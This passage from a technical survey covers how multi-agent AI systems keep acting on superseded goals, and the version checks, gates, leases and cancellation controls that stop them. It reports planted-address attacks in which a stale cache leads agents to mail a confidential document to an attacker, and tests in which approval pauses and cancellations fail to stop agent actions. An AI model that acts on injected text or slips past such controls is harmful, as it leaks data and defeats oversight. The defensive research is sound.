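The fourth row is stricter than necessary, since the plan already reflects the cancellation.

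Finding F takes more work when the plan didn't come directly from the requirement. The planner may have used a colleague's review, which in turn used version 3. PlanFence recovers the version by following the links:

1. It starts at the plan and looks up the records that the plan links to.
2. If a record isn't one of the declared items, it follows that record's own links. This takes it through the review to the requirement.
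3. If a record is a declared item, it notes the version and goes no further along that branch. A plan made from version 4 therefore counts as version 4, although version 4 may link back to version 3 as its predecessor.
4. It follows every remaining branch in the same way.
5. If it has found exactly one version of each declared item, those versions make up F. If it has found none or more than one for any item, it blocks the action.

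The last step matters when a plan draws on more than one version. A new country plan might combine the recipients from version 8 with a cost estimate based on version 7. The search would find both versions and block the plan, whereas a check that stopped at the first match could find version 8 and release it.

Each record's identifier depends on its content and links, so changing either creates a different record. Fetching version 4 into the agent's memory changes C but leaves F at 3, so updating the memory can't make an old plan look current.

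When the versions disagree, PlanFence allows one replacement plan. The agent writes it from the refreshed inputs, the application stores it with new links, and PlanFence checks the versions again. If they still disagree, PlanFence blocks the action.

### Inputs that nobody recorded

All of this depends on the links being complete and accurate. Chen and colleagues assume that the links identify the inputs recorded for each plan, and that the declared items cover everything shared that matters to the action. The application can meet much of this requirement by logging which records it put into the model's context, without asking the model what it relied on.

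PlanFence compares versions only for items that the application declares. For example, if the application declared the recipients of the price notices but not the letter template, a plan that used the old wording would still pass after the template was corrected, because all its declared inputs would be current.

Declaring more items is safe if the plan links to each one, and at worst causes unnecessary replanning. But PlanFence can block a plan that is linked to one declared item only through another. For example, the recipient list comes from a table of customers' countries. If the application declares both but the plan links only to the list, the search stops before reaching the table, so PlanFence finds no version for the table and blocks the plan. The application can avoid this by linking the plan directly to both.

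Old records must also stay available as long as any plan links to them, because PlanFence has to read the old requirement to identify it. If a memory store deleted version 7 as soon as version 8 arrived, PlanFence could not check any plan from version 7, including plans for Canada.

### The session log and the inherited plan

Applications can also avoid attaching links by having a server track what each agent reads. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, describes a server that sits between agents and their shared records and logs the name and version of each record an agent fetches. When the agent tries to save its work, the server compares the logged versions with the current ones and rejects the write if any other record has changed.

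In Khan's example, one agent writes a database migration after reading version 3 of a schema, which is for PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the schema to SQLite, creating version 4. The server rejects the migration, and the first agent reads the new schema and tries again. In a test with four agents planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 writes relied on outdated reads when the server didn't enforce the version check. When it did, none of the 638 accepted writes relied on outdated reads.

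The agents need no extra code, but the log can't cover everything that influences them. In coding tasks, 73.9% of agents' references to shared records were to records they hadn't fetched in the same step. Most of these came from earlier in the conversation. Because the server keeps its log for the whole session, the log contained 99.8% of the records that agents reported using. But agents overstated what they had used, and Khan estimates that the log covers less than 70% of the records that actually shaped their work.

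A more basic problem with a session log is that the server can't use it to detect an outdated plan that one agent inherits from another. If the plan was based on version 3 of the requirement, only the planner's session shows that. The acting agent's session contains the plan and version 4 of the requirement, both current, so the server detects no conflict.

Chen and colleagues tested this by replaying 30 recorded decisions through S-Bus. S-Bus detected all 30 changes to the requirement when the same session made the plan and acted on it. It detected none when another session inherited the plan, so all 30 outdated actions went ahead. The researchers then used S-Bus's option for declaring inputs to supply the versions that the planner had read, and the same check detected all 30 changes. PlanFence detected 29, and the remaining trial timed out at startup. The comparison shows that the checking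 rule was adequate and that S-Bus had lacked only the planner's input versions.

PlanFence was also tested on 30 live workflows with five agents each, covering reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. In each workflow, the requirement changed once, after planning and before the main action. A method that refreshed only the acting agent's memory used the outdated plan all 30 times. PlanFence completed all 30 tasks, as did a shared service that kept the lineage centrally.

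The first result makes the memory-only method look worse than it is, because the method fetched the new requirement only after the agent had chosen its action. In a later experiment, the acting agent received the new requirement before choosing and took the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. It still completed none of the tasks, because a downstream agent that audited the result was reading the old requirement and changed the action to match it. PlanFence also gives the checked inputs to the auditor, so some of its advantage comes from passing the information on after the check.

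All the live agents used one model family, and each workflow had only one planned revision. PlanFence allows only one replacement plan, so it blocked all nine live attempts in which the requirement changed again while an agent was writing the replacement. That is reasonable for price notices, since users seldom change their minds twice within a few seconds. Up-to-date inputs also don't guarantee a correct decision, as two of the 30 recorded decisions were wrong even when nothing had changed.

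### Following the links forward

PlanFence checks a plan's inputs just before an action, so until then agents can keep reading the old country plan and writing letters from it. A shared service can instead start from the changed input and look for everything derived from it.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps links between memory records in a service that all agents use. In the paper's example, a faulty lookup reports that an order qualifies for a refund. One agent adds this to a customer profile, and another may issue the refund. When someone withdraws the original report, MemTX follows the links to every record that came from it. It revokes conclusions, sets summaries aside until someone rebuilds them, and flags any refund already issued.

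If the price-notice system worked this way, it could trace the 10:05 change from the recipient list to the country plan and the queued EU tasks within moments. Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million states of a small version of the protocol and found none in which the repair missed a linked record. In their own suite of 90 test cases, turning the repair off lowered task success by about 11 percentage points.

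The weak point is again a missing link between a piece of text and its source. In some of the harder MemTX tests, an agent copied private text into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. Every model failed all of these cases, both with MemTX and with the eight alternatives. GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to inspect. Similarly, a subagent working on the price notices could read the country plan and save the note "next: Madrid, then Seville" without declaring the plan as its source, and the note would then remain after the plan was withdrawn.

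Automatic logging could close part of this gap. If the program around the subagent linked each new note to every record the subagent had read, the Madrid note would lead back to the country plan. The program would also link notes to records that didn't matter, which would cause extra rechecking. Chen and colleagues leave automatic capture of links during memory searches to future work.

If memories were stored without links, a system can try to infer which of them a change affects. *TRACE* (2026) first proposes older statements that a new observation might undermine, then checks each against the original observations and their order. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one, whereas a conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary. The idea goes back to truth-maintenance systems of the 1970s, which revised beliefs when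 the reasons for them changed. TRACE can find a note like the one about Madrid, but it relies on interpreting text correctly, while MemTX and PlanFence only compare identifiers.

| Where the system keeps lineage | When it finds outdated work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The session (S-Bus) | When an agent saves its work | Inputs that another session read, unless the application supplies them |
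| A shared service (MemTX) | When someone withdraws an input | Copies whose source nobody declared |
| The plan itself (PlanFence) | Just before an action | Inputs that the application didn't record or declare |

### Version stamps on remembered fixes

Some memories have little to do with the goal. At 10:02 a subagent may have learned that the mail service rejects Canadian addresses without a province code, which is still true under version 8. The stamp on that memory should refer to the mail service's rules. If it carried only the goal version, the goal change at 10:05 would make the memory suspect for no reason, and the memory would still look current after a later change to the rules.

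*Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu and Canedo, 2026) applies this idea to fixes that agents remember from failed requests. When a server rejects a request, it sends back a suggested correction, the name of the data table the correction depends on and the table's current version. The agent stores all three. Later replies, including successful ones, list the current version of every table, so the program that manages the agent's memory can delete a fix once its table has changed. A fix that depends on two tables carries both versions.

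As with the goal, it matters how much data shares one version. If one row of a table changed and the program deleted every fix from that table, it also removed fixes that still worked. Five of the seven models then never succeeded on the first try at the kinds of request that used the same table. When the server reported which rows had changed, the program deleted only the fixes that were out of date. Across about 9,400 runs, the version stamps never failed, and they made replies about 15% larger.

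Wu and Canedo also found that a server has to trace the effects of a change through the old data. In one test, a customer plan's promotional code changes from SUMMERSALE25 to WINTERLAUNCH26. The new table no longer links to the summer code, so the server follows the links from before the update to find fixes that depend on that code. A goal register would have the same problem at 10:05, because version 8 doesn't mention France or Germany and only the links from version 7 lead to their tasks.

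A model may fail to use a memory even when the memory's stamp is valid. Given identical replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the valid fixes on the first try every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so at most 11% of the time because Sonnet avoided adding fields that weren't in the original request.

### Deleted text in the model's cache

A model may be working from the old goal even when the tags are correct and the transcript is clean. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a *key/value cache* so that it doesn't have to process the same text again at the next step. If an application deletes part of the conversation but keeps the cache, the model continues from results computed from the deleted part.

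Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this affects what agents do. In their scenario, an agent has to deliver a confidential document to an approved recipient, but a tentative branch of the conversation names an attacker's address instead. The application rejects the branch, removes it from the transcript and asks the agent to deliver the document. The researchers gave the model the same new text with either the old cache or a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

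Across seven open models and several kinds of planted text, the agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one. In every case, the old cache led to the same outcome as leaving the rejected text in the conversation. Even when the planted text mentioned the address neutrally instead of giving a command, the agent sent the document in 7 of 21 cases with the old cache. Two models failed all nine of their cases, and three failed none.

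A standard rollback feature didn't help. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, correctly returned the conversation to an earlier point in all 45 test cases. But it doesn't control the cache, and the agent still chose the attacker's address in 25 of them. In a separate test on the same five models, telling them to distrust rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14.

The problem affects applications that keep a session's cache after editing the conversation. It doesn't affect servers such as vLLM, which reuse cached results only for text in the new request. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how the hidden caches of commercial providers behave.

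For the price notices, the orchestrator might replace version 7 with version 8 in the German subagent's transcript at 10:07 and mark its next requests 8. If the session kept its old cache, the model could go on writing to German customers, and a version check would accept the requests because they were marked 8. The experiments used planted addresses rather than superseded goals, so they don't show how often this would happen. For both planted addresses and superseded goals, the application can fix the problem by cutting the cache back to the point before the deleted text, restoring a saved copy from that point, or rebuilding the cache from the new transcript. This requirement would fit naturally in the reuse condition of RETIRE's SUPERSEDE call. An orchestrator without such a call can start the subagent in a new session under version 8, though the model would have to process the subagent's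 instructions again.

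## Checking the version where an effect takes place

After 10:05, requests marked 7 and requests marked 8 can reach the mail service in any order. The mail service has to compare each number with a reference value, and receivers commonly use one of two rules for this.

Under the *highest-seen rule*, the receiver stores the highest version it has received so far, h. When a request with version v arrives:

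1. If v < h, refuse the request.
2. Otherwise, set h to v and apply the effect.

Under the *exact-match rule*, the receiver compares v with c, the current version in the goal register:

1. If v ≠ c, refuse the request.
2. Otherwise, apply the effect.

The highest-seen rule suits locks because a new lock holder usually contacts the receiver soon after taking the lock. The documentation for Hazelcast, a data platform with its own lock service, describes a case in which the new holder's token reaches the shared service before the old holder resumes.

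A change of goal may produce such contact only after a delay, or not at all. The first version 8 request reaches the mail service only when a subagent has finished a letter under version 8, which could take several minutes. Until then h stays at 7, and the service accepts every letter to Germany. If the user had called off the whole job, no version 8 request would arrive, and the letters would continue until the queue was empty. The register can prevent this by sending the mail service a message containing only the new version number, which raises h to 8 as soon as it arrives.

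The exact-match rule doesn't depend on a version 8 request, but the mail service needs the current value of c. If it checks the register for every letter, it can't send anything while the register is down. If it keeps its own copy of c, the copy may be out of date.

| What the mail service has | Request marked | Highest-seen | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No version 8 request yet, direct access to the register | 7 | Accept | Refuse |
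| One version 8 request, direct access to the register | 7 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No version 8 request yet, an old copy showing 7 | 7 | Accept | Accept |
| No version 8 request yet, an old copy showing 7 | 8 | Accept | Refuse |

If the exact-match rule checks against an old copy of the version number, it accepts work done under the superseded goal and blocks work done under the current one. Under the highest-seen rule, a single version number that is too high can block later work. If a bug marked one letter as version 80, the mail service would refuse all later letters until the goal reached version 80. The exact-match rule would refuse only the faulty letter.

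Both rules also refuse letters to Canada marked 7 until the orchestrator reissues those tasks under version 8.

### Random labels instead of numbers

Kleppmann criticised the Redlock algorithm because its random tokens are unordered. Its designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, argued in a blog reply that a unique token is enough (antirez, 2016). In his scheme, a client writes its token into the shared resource, reads and changes the data, and then uses compare-and-swap to write the result back only if the resource still holds that token.

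The method handles Kleppmann's example. Client 1 leaves label A and pauses, and client 2 replaces that label with B. When client 1 resumes, its write fails because the label is no longer A.

The result is different if client 1 pauses before leaving its label. Client 2 leaves B, then client 1 resumes and replaces it with A. Client 2's write fails and client 1's succeeds, although client 2 holds the lock. For a shared file this may be tolerable, because client 1 reads the file after leaving its label and so doesn't overwrite anything it hasn't read. Sanfilippo makes the related point that clients may not reach the resource in the order they got the lock.

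The order of goals matters, so version 8 must take precedence even if a subagent working on version 7 is the last to contact the mail service. If subagents could set the label, one that resumed at 10:07 could reinstate the superseded goal.

Random labels work if only the goal register can set them. The mail service then follows the exact-match rule, accepting a request only if its label matches, so the labels need no order. But numbers still help when the register's messages arrive out of order. If the message for version 9 arrives before the one for version 8, a mail service that uses numbers can ignore version 8, while one that uses random labels would replace the current label with an old one. The register could write each message as "replace A with B", but the mail service would then have to refuse or hold the later message until the earlier one arrived. Using numbers is simpler because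 the register already has them.

Sanfilippo also objected that a store which can reject old tokens hardly needs a lock, since it can already prevent conflicting writes. This objection doesn't apply to goal versions, which aren't meant to prevent conflicts between workers. His other objection, that people often use locks for things that can't check a token, such as another company's web service or a physical object, does apply. An outside mail provider, for example, may have nowhere to store a goal version. The company sending the mail would then have to run its own gateway in front of the provider, and the check and the effect would take place in different programs.

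### One step for the check and the effect

The *commit point* is the last moment when the system can still withhold an effect. For a letter, this is when the provider hands it over for delivery. If the goal changes at 10:05, and the gateway passes a letter to the provider just before then but the provider hands it over just after, the letter goes out under a superseded goal even though the gateway's check was correct.

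Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. To prevent it, the receiver has to check the version and apply the effect in one atomic step, as the goal register does when it saves a change.

In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues measured how much it matters where the check happens. In their example, a planner built on a language model decides to restart a factory conveyor. The model takes about a second, and the command may then wait for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam.

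They tested checks in several places, using emulated and physical equipment with software controllers. A check against a *replica*, a copy of the state that may lag behind its owner, always left an unprotected interval, so it missed pauses that came between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller's scan, the cycle in which it reads inputs and sets outputs, closed the interval, and only for state that the controller owned.

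The researchers compared two checks inside the controller. An interlock blocks a restart while the line is paused. A *version-conditional command* names the state version the planner relied on, and the controller rejects the command if that version has changed. If the operator pauses the line and then undoes the pause, the interlock lets the old command through, but the version-conditional check rejects it. A mail service that only checked whether the EU was currently excluded would have the same gap after 10:20, when version 9 repeats version 7.

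The version-conditional check can also reject valid work. When the whole factory cell shared one version, unrelated updates caused the system to revoke valid commands, in the worst case all of them. Limiting each version to the data that a command reads avoided this, unless that data included a continuously changing signal. Avoiding it then required changing the version only when a stated condition became true or false. For the price notices, that condition would be "this customer's country is not excluded", which would let the letters to Canada through. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes ATR, a similar method for agents that distinguishes a changed version from a change that conflicts with the agent's decision.

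A gateway can make its own part of the process atomic. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), several gateway processes share one database, and a single transaction checks a call's credentials, checks that its epoch is still open, and records a lease for the call. Closing the epoch uses the same lock as this transaction, so a call can get a lease only before closing begins. If the database is unavailable, the gateway sends nothing.

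Calls that already have a lease are allowed to finish after the epoch closes. That makes sense when a tool is being replaced, but with the price notices, every letter admitted just before 10:05 would still go out. The company would at least have an exact list of those letters, but to stop them it would need another check at the handover.

Some receivers don't offer an atomic step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate a web browser. The page can change in the seconds the model takes to decide where to click, and the browser treats the agent's click like any other input. Checking the page again immediately before the click shortens the interval but doesn't remove it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) merges pairs of tool calls, one that checks something and one that relies on the check, into a single tool. A merged tool for checking the version and sending a letter would take the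 model's thinking time out of the interval, though some network delay would remain.

Even an atomic refusal applies only to the request it refuses. If the mail service refuses the retry of the Italian request at 10:06, the original may already have gone through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* therefore uses an epoch to block later requests but never treats it as evidence that an earlier effect didn't happen.

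### What cancelling a run leaves running

It would be simpler if the orchestrator could cancel the EU work. Agent frameworks let a developer require a person's approval before an action, cancel a run, or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls prevent effects in six widely used open-source frameworks.

The main tests used no language model because Khan was testing what a framework does with a given plan. Khan built very small workflows from ordinary functions and designed each workflow to expose one kind of failure. Each workflow's side effect was a log entry, which showed whether the effect came before or after the pause, cancellation or timeout. Khan defined each failure before running the test, so every result was a yes or no.

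| Framework | Action in the same step as an approval request | Action in a cancelled run | Action past its time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Happened during the pause | Happened if on a worker thread | Happened |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Happened during the pause | Happened if on a worker thread | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Happened during the pause | Happened if on a worker thread | Happened |
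| OpenAI Agents SDK | Happened during the pause | Happened if on a worker thread | Stopped, or the framework refused to set the limit |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Happened if on a worker thread | Happened, and the caller had to wait for it |
| LangGraph.js | Happened during the pause | Happened | Happened |

The approval failure occurred when one branch of a workflow asked for approval while another branch in the same step performed an action. The framework paused only the branch that had asked, so the action had finished by the time a person could reject anything. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps or the 363 actions that depended on the approval did.

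Khan tested whether models produce such plans by running four of them through LangGraph on three tasks likely to trigger the failure. An action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including 133 of 300 with GPT-4o and none of 300 with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model issued the sensitive action together with another call, the action went ahead. The failure depends heavily on the task, however. On τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, models mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches observed there combined a sensitive action with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two changes together in 9 of its 52 batches.

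The cancellation results matter most for a change of goal. Python can interrupt asynchronous code while it waits, but it can't stop an ordinary function running on a worker thread. If the German subagent's mail function is running on such a thread at 10:05, the orchestrator gets confirmation that the run has ended, but the letter still goes out afterwards.

### An external gate

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. Each request names its run and has a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

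1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Cancelling a run also discards the actions that SoundGate is holding for it. A leftover thread can keep computing, but its request for permission fails. The gate blocked every failure it was designed for in all six frameworks, and no action escaped it in the 1,200 runs with live models. It added about a millisecond to each write.

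SoundGate checks runs, not goal versions, but the company could combine the two. If the orchestrator gave each country's version 7 tasks their own run, it could cancel the EU runs at 10:05 and let Canada's continue. The gate would then reject the cancelled runs even if no newer request had arrived, which the highest-seen rule can't do.

One interval remains between SoundGate releasing an action and the tool performing it, and SoundGate can't call back an action it has released. A letter released just before 10:05 may reach a customer under version 8.

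The gate also has to cover every route to an effect, which security engineers call *complete mediation*. In the simplest setup, developers wrap each tool in code that checks with the gate first. If they forget to wrap one, its actions go through without an error. Khan also tested stricter setups in which the operating system lets a tool's process connect only to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails the first time it tries to connect to anything else, so somebody notices. Shared files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

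Suppose the customer database emails people whenever their price changes. A subagent that updates a French customer's price would trigger an email without contacting the mail service. Restricting the subagent's network access wouldn't stop the email, because the database sends it. The company would have to check the goal version on the price update itself.

### Current facts without a current approval

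Suppose the head of sales has approved the letters but withdraws the approval at 10:15. The goal is still at version 8 and nobody has edited the template, so every version check passes.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studies such cases. The solution is *commit-time authorization*, which requires a complete and current justification for the exact effect at the moment it takes place. A justification has up to five parts:

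- The grant is a live approval that covers this effect.
- The premises are the facts that the approval relied on, such as the goal version, and they must still hold.
- The dependencies are earlier steps that must be complete.
- The binding shows that the request has the target, operation and content that the grant covers.
- Eligibility means that the branch of work making the request is still active.

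All the parts must come from the same justification. To see why, suppose someone gives approval 3 for the notices under version 7. After the goal moves to version 8, a colleague gives approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

A receiver that checks each fact separately looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It also looks for an approval record that names the current goal version, version 8, and finds the record of approval 4. Both facts are true and current, but no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this *evidence pooling*.

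If C is the set of justifications presented for effect x, the rule is

∃J ∈ C : Valid(x, J)

where Valid(x, J) means that every required part of J holds at the commit point. The faulty check only requires that, for each part, some justification in C supplies a valid one. To enforce the stricter rule, each part names the justification it belongs to. The receiver doesn't need every justification to be valid, so if two people have each approved the letters and one changes their mind, the other approval is enough.

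Pooling appears only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, but approvals that don't match the action are a known problem in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other 5, the approval stayed in force after a change to something it depended on, such as the contents of an approved script.

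In one experiment, the researcher withdrew an approval held by one service while the ticket, held by a separate service, stayed at version 7. If-Match, a standard web condition that applies a write only if the resource's version hasn't changed, let the write through. Rechecking both services before the write caught withdrawals made before the recheck but missed later ones. Each result was the same in all 15 runs. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, caught both kinds of withdrawal.

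In CommitGate, as with the mail service, the receiver can't lock another service's records while it acts. The approval service therefore issues a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact effect. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same atomic step as the write. A goal register could likewise issue a reservation for each letter. Reservations bound the remaining interval but don't remove it, because a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the approval no longer holds. If a reservation lasts τ and each clock is within ε of the correct time, a write can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued.

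Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that a receiver following these rules never applies an effect without a valid justification. The proof assumes that the check is atomic and that no write can bypass the receiver, and the model contains a counterexample for each condition. The proof also assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact. If the company forgot to list the goal version as a premise, an approval from before 10:05 would still release letters to Germany.

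### Text still leaving the model server

The model's output can also still reflect a superseded goal. If the orchestrator aborts a request at 10:05 while a model is writing the country plan for version 7, some of the text may already be in a queue between the server and the program that reads it.

Zhang and colleagues measured this on vLLM, a widely used model server. Across 18 ordinary aborts, the reading programs received 170 tokens, or pieces of text, from runs that had already been superseded. That is about nine per abort, which can be enough to complete a short tool call. With RETIRE, the versioned system described earlier, they received none.

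RETIRE separates two things that ordinary servers tie together. A request owns resources, such as memory and processor time. A version has *authority*, which is permission to deliver output or to save state for the current run. The old version can lose its authority immediately, even if the server needs longer to free its memory. The handover has five stages:

1. ADVANCE makes the new version current. From then on, the server rejects output and saved state from the old one.
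2. FENCE stops the old version from starting more work and makes sure that none of its processes can still write to shared state.
3. ALIGN finds the part of the old key/value cache that matches the beginning of the new context and checks that it is complete and safe to reuse.
4. RESUME starts the new version from that part.
5. RECLAIM frees the old version's remaining memory while the new version runs.

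Revocation has to come before the new run inherits the cache, because otherwise the old run could still change it. The server checks the version when it schedules work, when the model finishes a step, and when output enters the queue. It checks again when the reading program takes the output from the queue, to catch text that was superseded while it waited there.

In the tests that combined these checks with different ways of running a model, no superseded output got through, and the new run's output always matched that of a clean run. Most configurations had only three or five trials. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately damaged the inherited cache, the output changed in all three attempts, so the comparison could detect a bad handover. Replaying real bursts of interruptions also produced no superseded output.

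RETIRE's control ends when the application receives the text. If the old run has already delivered a complete request to send a letter, the server can't stop that request, so the check at the mail service is still necessary.

### Results that enter shared state

Shared memory needs the same check as the mail service, because other agents will act on whatever gets in. *AstronOS* treats the output of a model, person or tool as a *candidate result* until it has passed a check and the system has recorded it. Each step notes its *base version*, the version of the shared state that it started from. When the result comes back, the system follows two rules:

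1. If the base version is no longer current, reject the result. The only exception is a *rebase*, in which the system works out the proposed change again from the current state and repeats every check.
2. Record the result only if the version used in the check is still current at that moment.

The second rule makes the check atomic with the update. If at 10:09 a subagent returned a new country plan based on version 7, the system would keep the plan out of shared memory, so no one could follow it.

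The software does less than this design requires. *AstronOS* acknowledges that only analyses run by its central service always record a base version. Tasks sent to a user's own computer don't have to include one. For those tasks, the system checks that the result belongs to the current task and that the worker still holds its lease. A worker with a valid lease could therefore submit a plan for version 7. The published experiment didn't test conflicting updates, so it doesn't show how often this would matter.

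The atomic step also covers only the system's own records. If a task emails customers before it returns its result, the system can reject the result, but the emails have already gone out.

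## How soon each component must learn of the new goal

At 10:05 the goal register moves to version 8, but the mail service, the orchestrator and the subagents may each keep their own copy of the goal. These copies update after the register does, and the delay affects how many letters still go to the EU and what the system can truthfully tell the user.

Engineers describe such delays with a *consistency model*, a rule stating which versions of shared data a component may see, and in what order. These models come from processor and database design. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* noted that nobody had formally defined one for memory shared by several agents. Without one, according to *Always-On Agents*, writes from different agents can combine into a state that no agent intended. A goal is simpler than general agent memory because a single register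 orders all its changes, so the existing models apply almost directly.

### Five models applied to the goal register

Suppose the user's app sends the change at 10:05:00 and the register confirms it at 10:05:02.

Linearizability, the strictest of the five models, requires each operation to appear to happen at a single instant between its call and its response (Herlihy and Wing, *Linearizability*). Once the user's app shows the confirmation, any component that reads the goal gets version 8 or later. A component that reads it at 10:05:01 may get the old version or the new one, because the change is still in progress.

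This guarantee applies only to reads, so a subagent that reads version 7 at 10:04 and doesn't check again can write to Lyon at 10:30 without violating linearizability.

Under *causal consistency*, a component that sees a change also sees everything the change depended on. Suppose the orchestrator reads version 8 of the goal and then stores a new country plan. A subagent that has read the new plan can no longer get version 7 when it asks for the goal, so the user can rely on no subagent following the new plan with the old goal. A subagent can still have the new goal and an old plan, like the agent in the warehouse, because version 8 doesn't depend on a plan that the orchestrator wrote afterwards.

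*Monotonic reads* means that a component never goes back to an older version after reading a newer one. This matters when its requests go to different copies of the register, some of which update more slowly than others. A subagent that has stopped writing to the EU won't start again because it read an old copy. However, a subagent that has never seen version 8 can stay at version 7 under this guarantee.

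*Bounded staleness* limits how out of date a read can be. With a limit of 60 seconds, every read reflects all changes more than 60 seconds old, so every component that reads the goal from 10:06:02 onward gets version 8. The other three weaker models set no such limit.

Under *eventual consistency*, every copy reaches version 8 at some point if nobody changes the goal again. No log can show a violation, because a copy still at version 7 when the log ends might update later.

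| Model | A timeline it permits | A timeline it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | The mail service asks at 10:05:01 and gets 7, then asks at 10:05:03 and gets 8 | The mail service asks at 10:05:03 and gets 7 |
| Causal consistency | A subagent reads the old plan at 10:30, gets 7 and writes to Lyon | A subagent reads the plan made under version 8, then asks for the goal and gets 7 |
| Monotonic reads | A subagent gets 7 at 10:06, 10:15 and 10:30 | A subagent gets 8 at 10:06 and 7 at 10:07 |
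| Bounded staleness (60 seconds) | A subagent gets 7 at 10:05:50 and writes to Lyon | A subagent gets 7 at 10:06:10 |
| Eventual consistency | A subagent gets 8 at 10:06, 7 at 10:07 and 8 at 11:00 | A copy stays at 7 forever although nobody changes the goal again |

One system can use several consistency models. Terry (2013), in *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball*, argues that storage services could offer readers more than just the strongest and weakest guarantees. A page that shows the user the job's progress could use eventual consistency, but the mail service needs a stronger guarantee.

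Current agent frameworks tend to spread changes slowly. *Token Coherence* (2026) instrumented the major orchestration frameworks and found that they resend a changed shared document in full to every agent at the next synchronization point. If the German subagent reaches that point only after finishing its batch, it works from version 7 until then. The paper proposes a method from processor caches, in which a short signal marks old copies as invalid and each agent fetches the new text when it next needs it. This may not save tokens, since a model reads its whole context at every call, but that matters little for a goal of a few sentences. The signal is useful here because the register can send it at 10:05 without waiting for a synchronization point.

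### Before telling the user that the old goal has ended

After the change, the user may want to know that no more letters will go to EU customers. The system can truthfully say so only if no receiver can still apply an effect under version 7. For each receiver, any one of these conditions is enough:

- The receiver consults a linearizable register for every effect, and the check and the effect are one atomic step.
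- The receiver has acknowledged version 8 and will refuse lower versions from then on, even after a restart.
- The receiver was relying on a lease on version 7, and the lease has run out.

To see why at least one of these conditions must hold, suppose none does for the public price list. Its copy of version 7 may never expire, and every message about version 8 may be late or lost. The register would receive the same information whether the price list was idle or about to publish a new price for France, so the system has no basis for telling the user that it has finished.

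The condition applies to receivers, such as the mail service, and not to subagents. Three subagents could acknowledge version 8 while the request from 10:04:58 was still on its way to the mail service with letters for Italy. A subagent that never learns of version 8 can waste money, but it can't send a letter if the mail service refuses its requests.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) works out a similar guarantee for withdrawn permissions. In its example, a task has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives a successful response to its cancellation request, revokes the task's credential and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still take the message from the queue and use the reservation, even though all three signs suggest that the task is over.

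The protocol starts with a *cut*, which retires the old epoch in a central ledger so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each receiver then installs a fence and reports which old requests it accepted before doing so. The coordinator also matches every message sent between components with a record of its outcome. Without this matching, two queues could both correctly report that they were empty while a message was travelling from one to the other.

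The result has three possible values. *Quiescent* means that the old permission can't cause any new effect, *not quiescent* means that the coordinator has found something still active, and *indeterminate* means that evidence is missing. Waiting longer never changes either of the other two results to *quiescent*. Leases are compatible with this rule because an enforced expiry, unlike a missing reply, is evidence that the holder must have stopped.

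Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 small scenarios without outside providers. A late effect got through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that made the cut but installed no fence. Runs with both the cut and the fence rejected it, including one with a restart and one with a leftover process. These runs check the protocol's logic but don't show how it performs with real services. The guarantee also requires a complete list of receivers. If an outside provider can't be queried or fenced, and gives neither an expiry time nor a final receipt, the result is indeterminate.

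Letters that the mail service accepted before its fence took effect may still arrive afterwards. The message to the user should therefore give the number of EU letters already accepted and say that no others will follow.

### A 30-second lease

If the mail service doesn't reply, the register can use a lease to work out when the old goal must have ended. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the method for copies of files. A server promises a client that nobody will change a file for a stated time without the client's approval. Before a change, the server waits until each leaseholder has either approved it and discarded its copy, or its lease has run out. The server grants no new leases on the file while a change is waiting, because otherwise the change might never go through.

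The client has to stop using its copy slightly early. If t_s is the lease term at the server and t_c is the time for which the client can use it, then

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where m_prop is the travel time of a message, m_proc is the time needed to send or receive one, and ε is the largest possible difference between the two clocks. Suppose the mail service has a 30-second lease, the message takes 0.1 seconds in total, and the clocks differ by at most 1 second. The mail service can then use the lease for 30 − 0.1 − 1 = 28.9 seconds.

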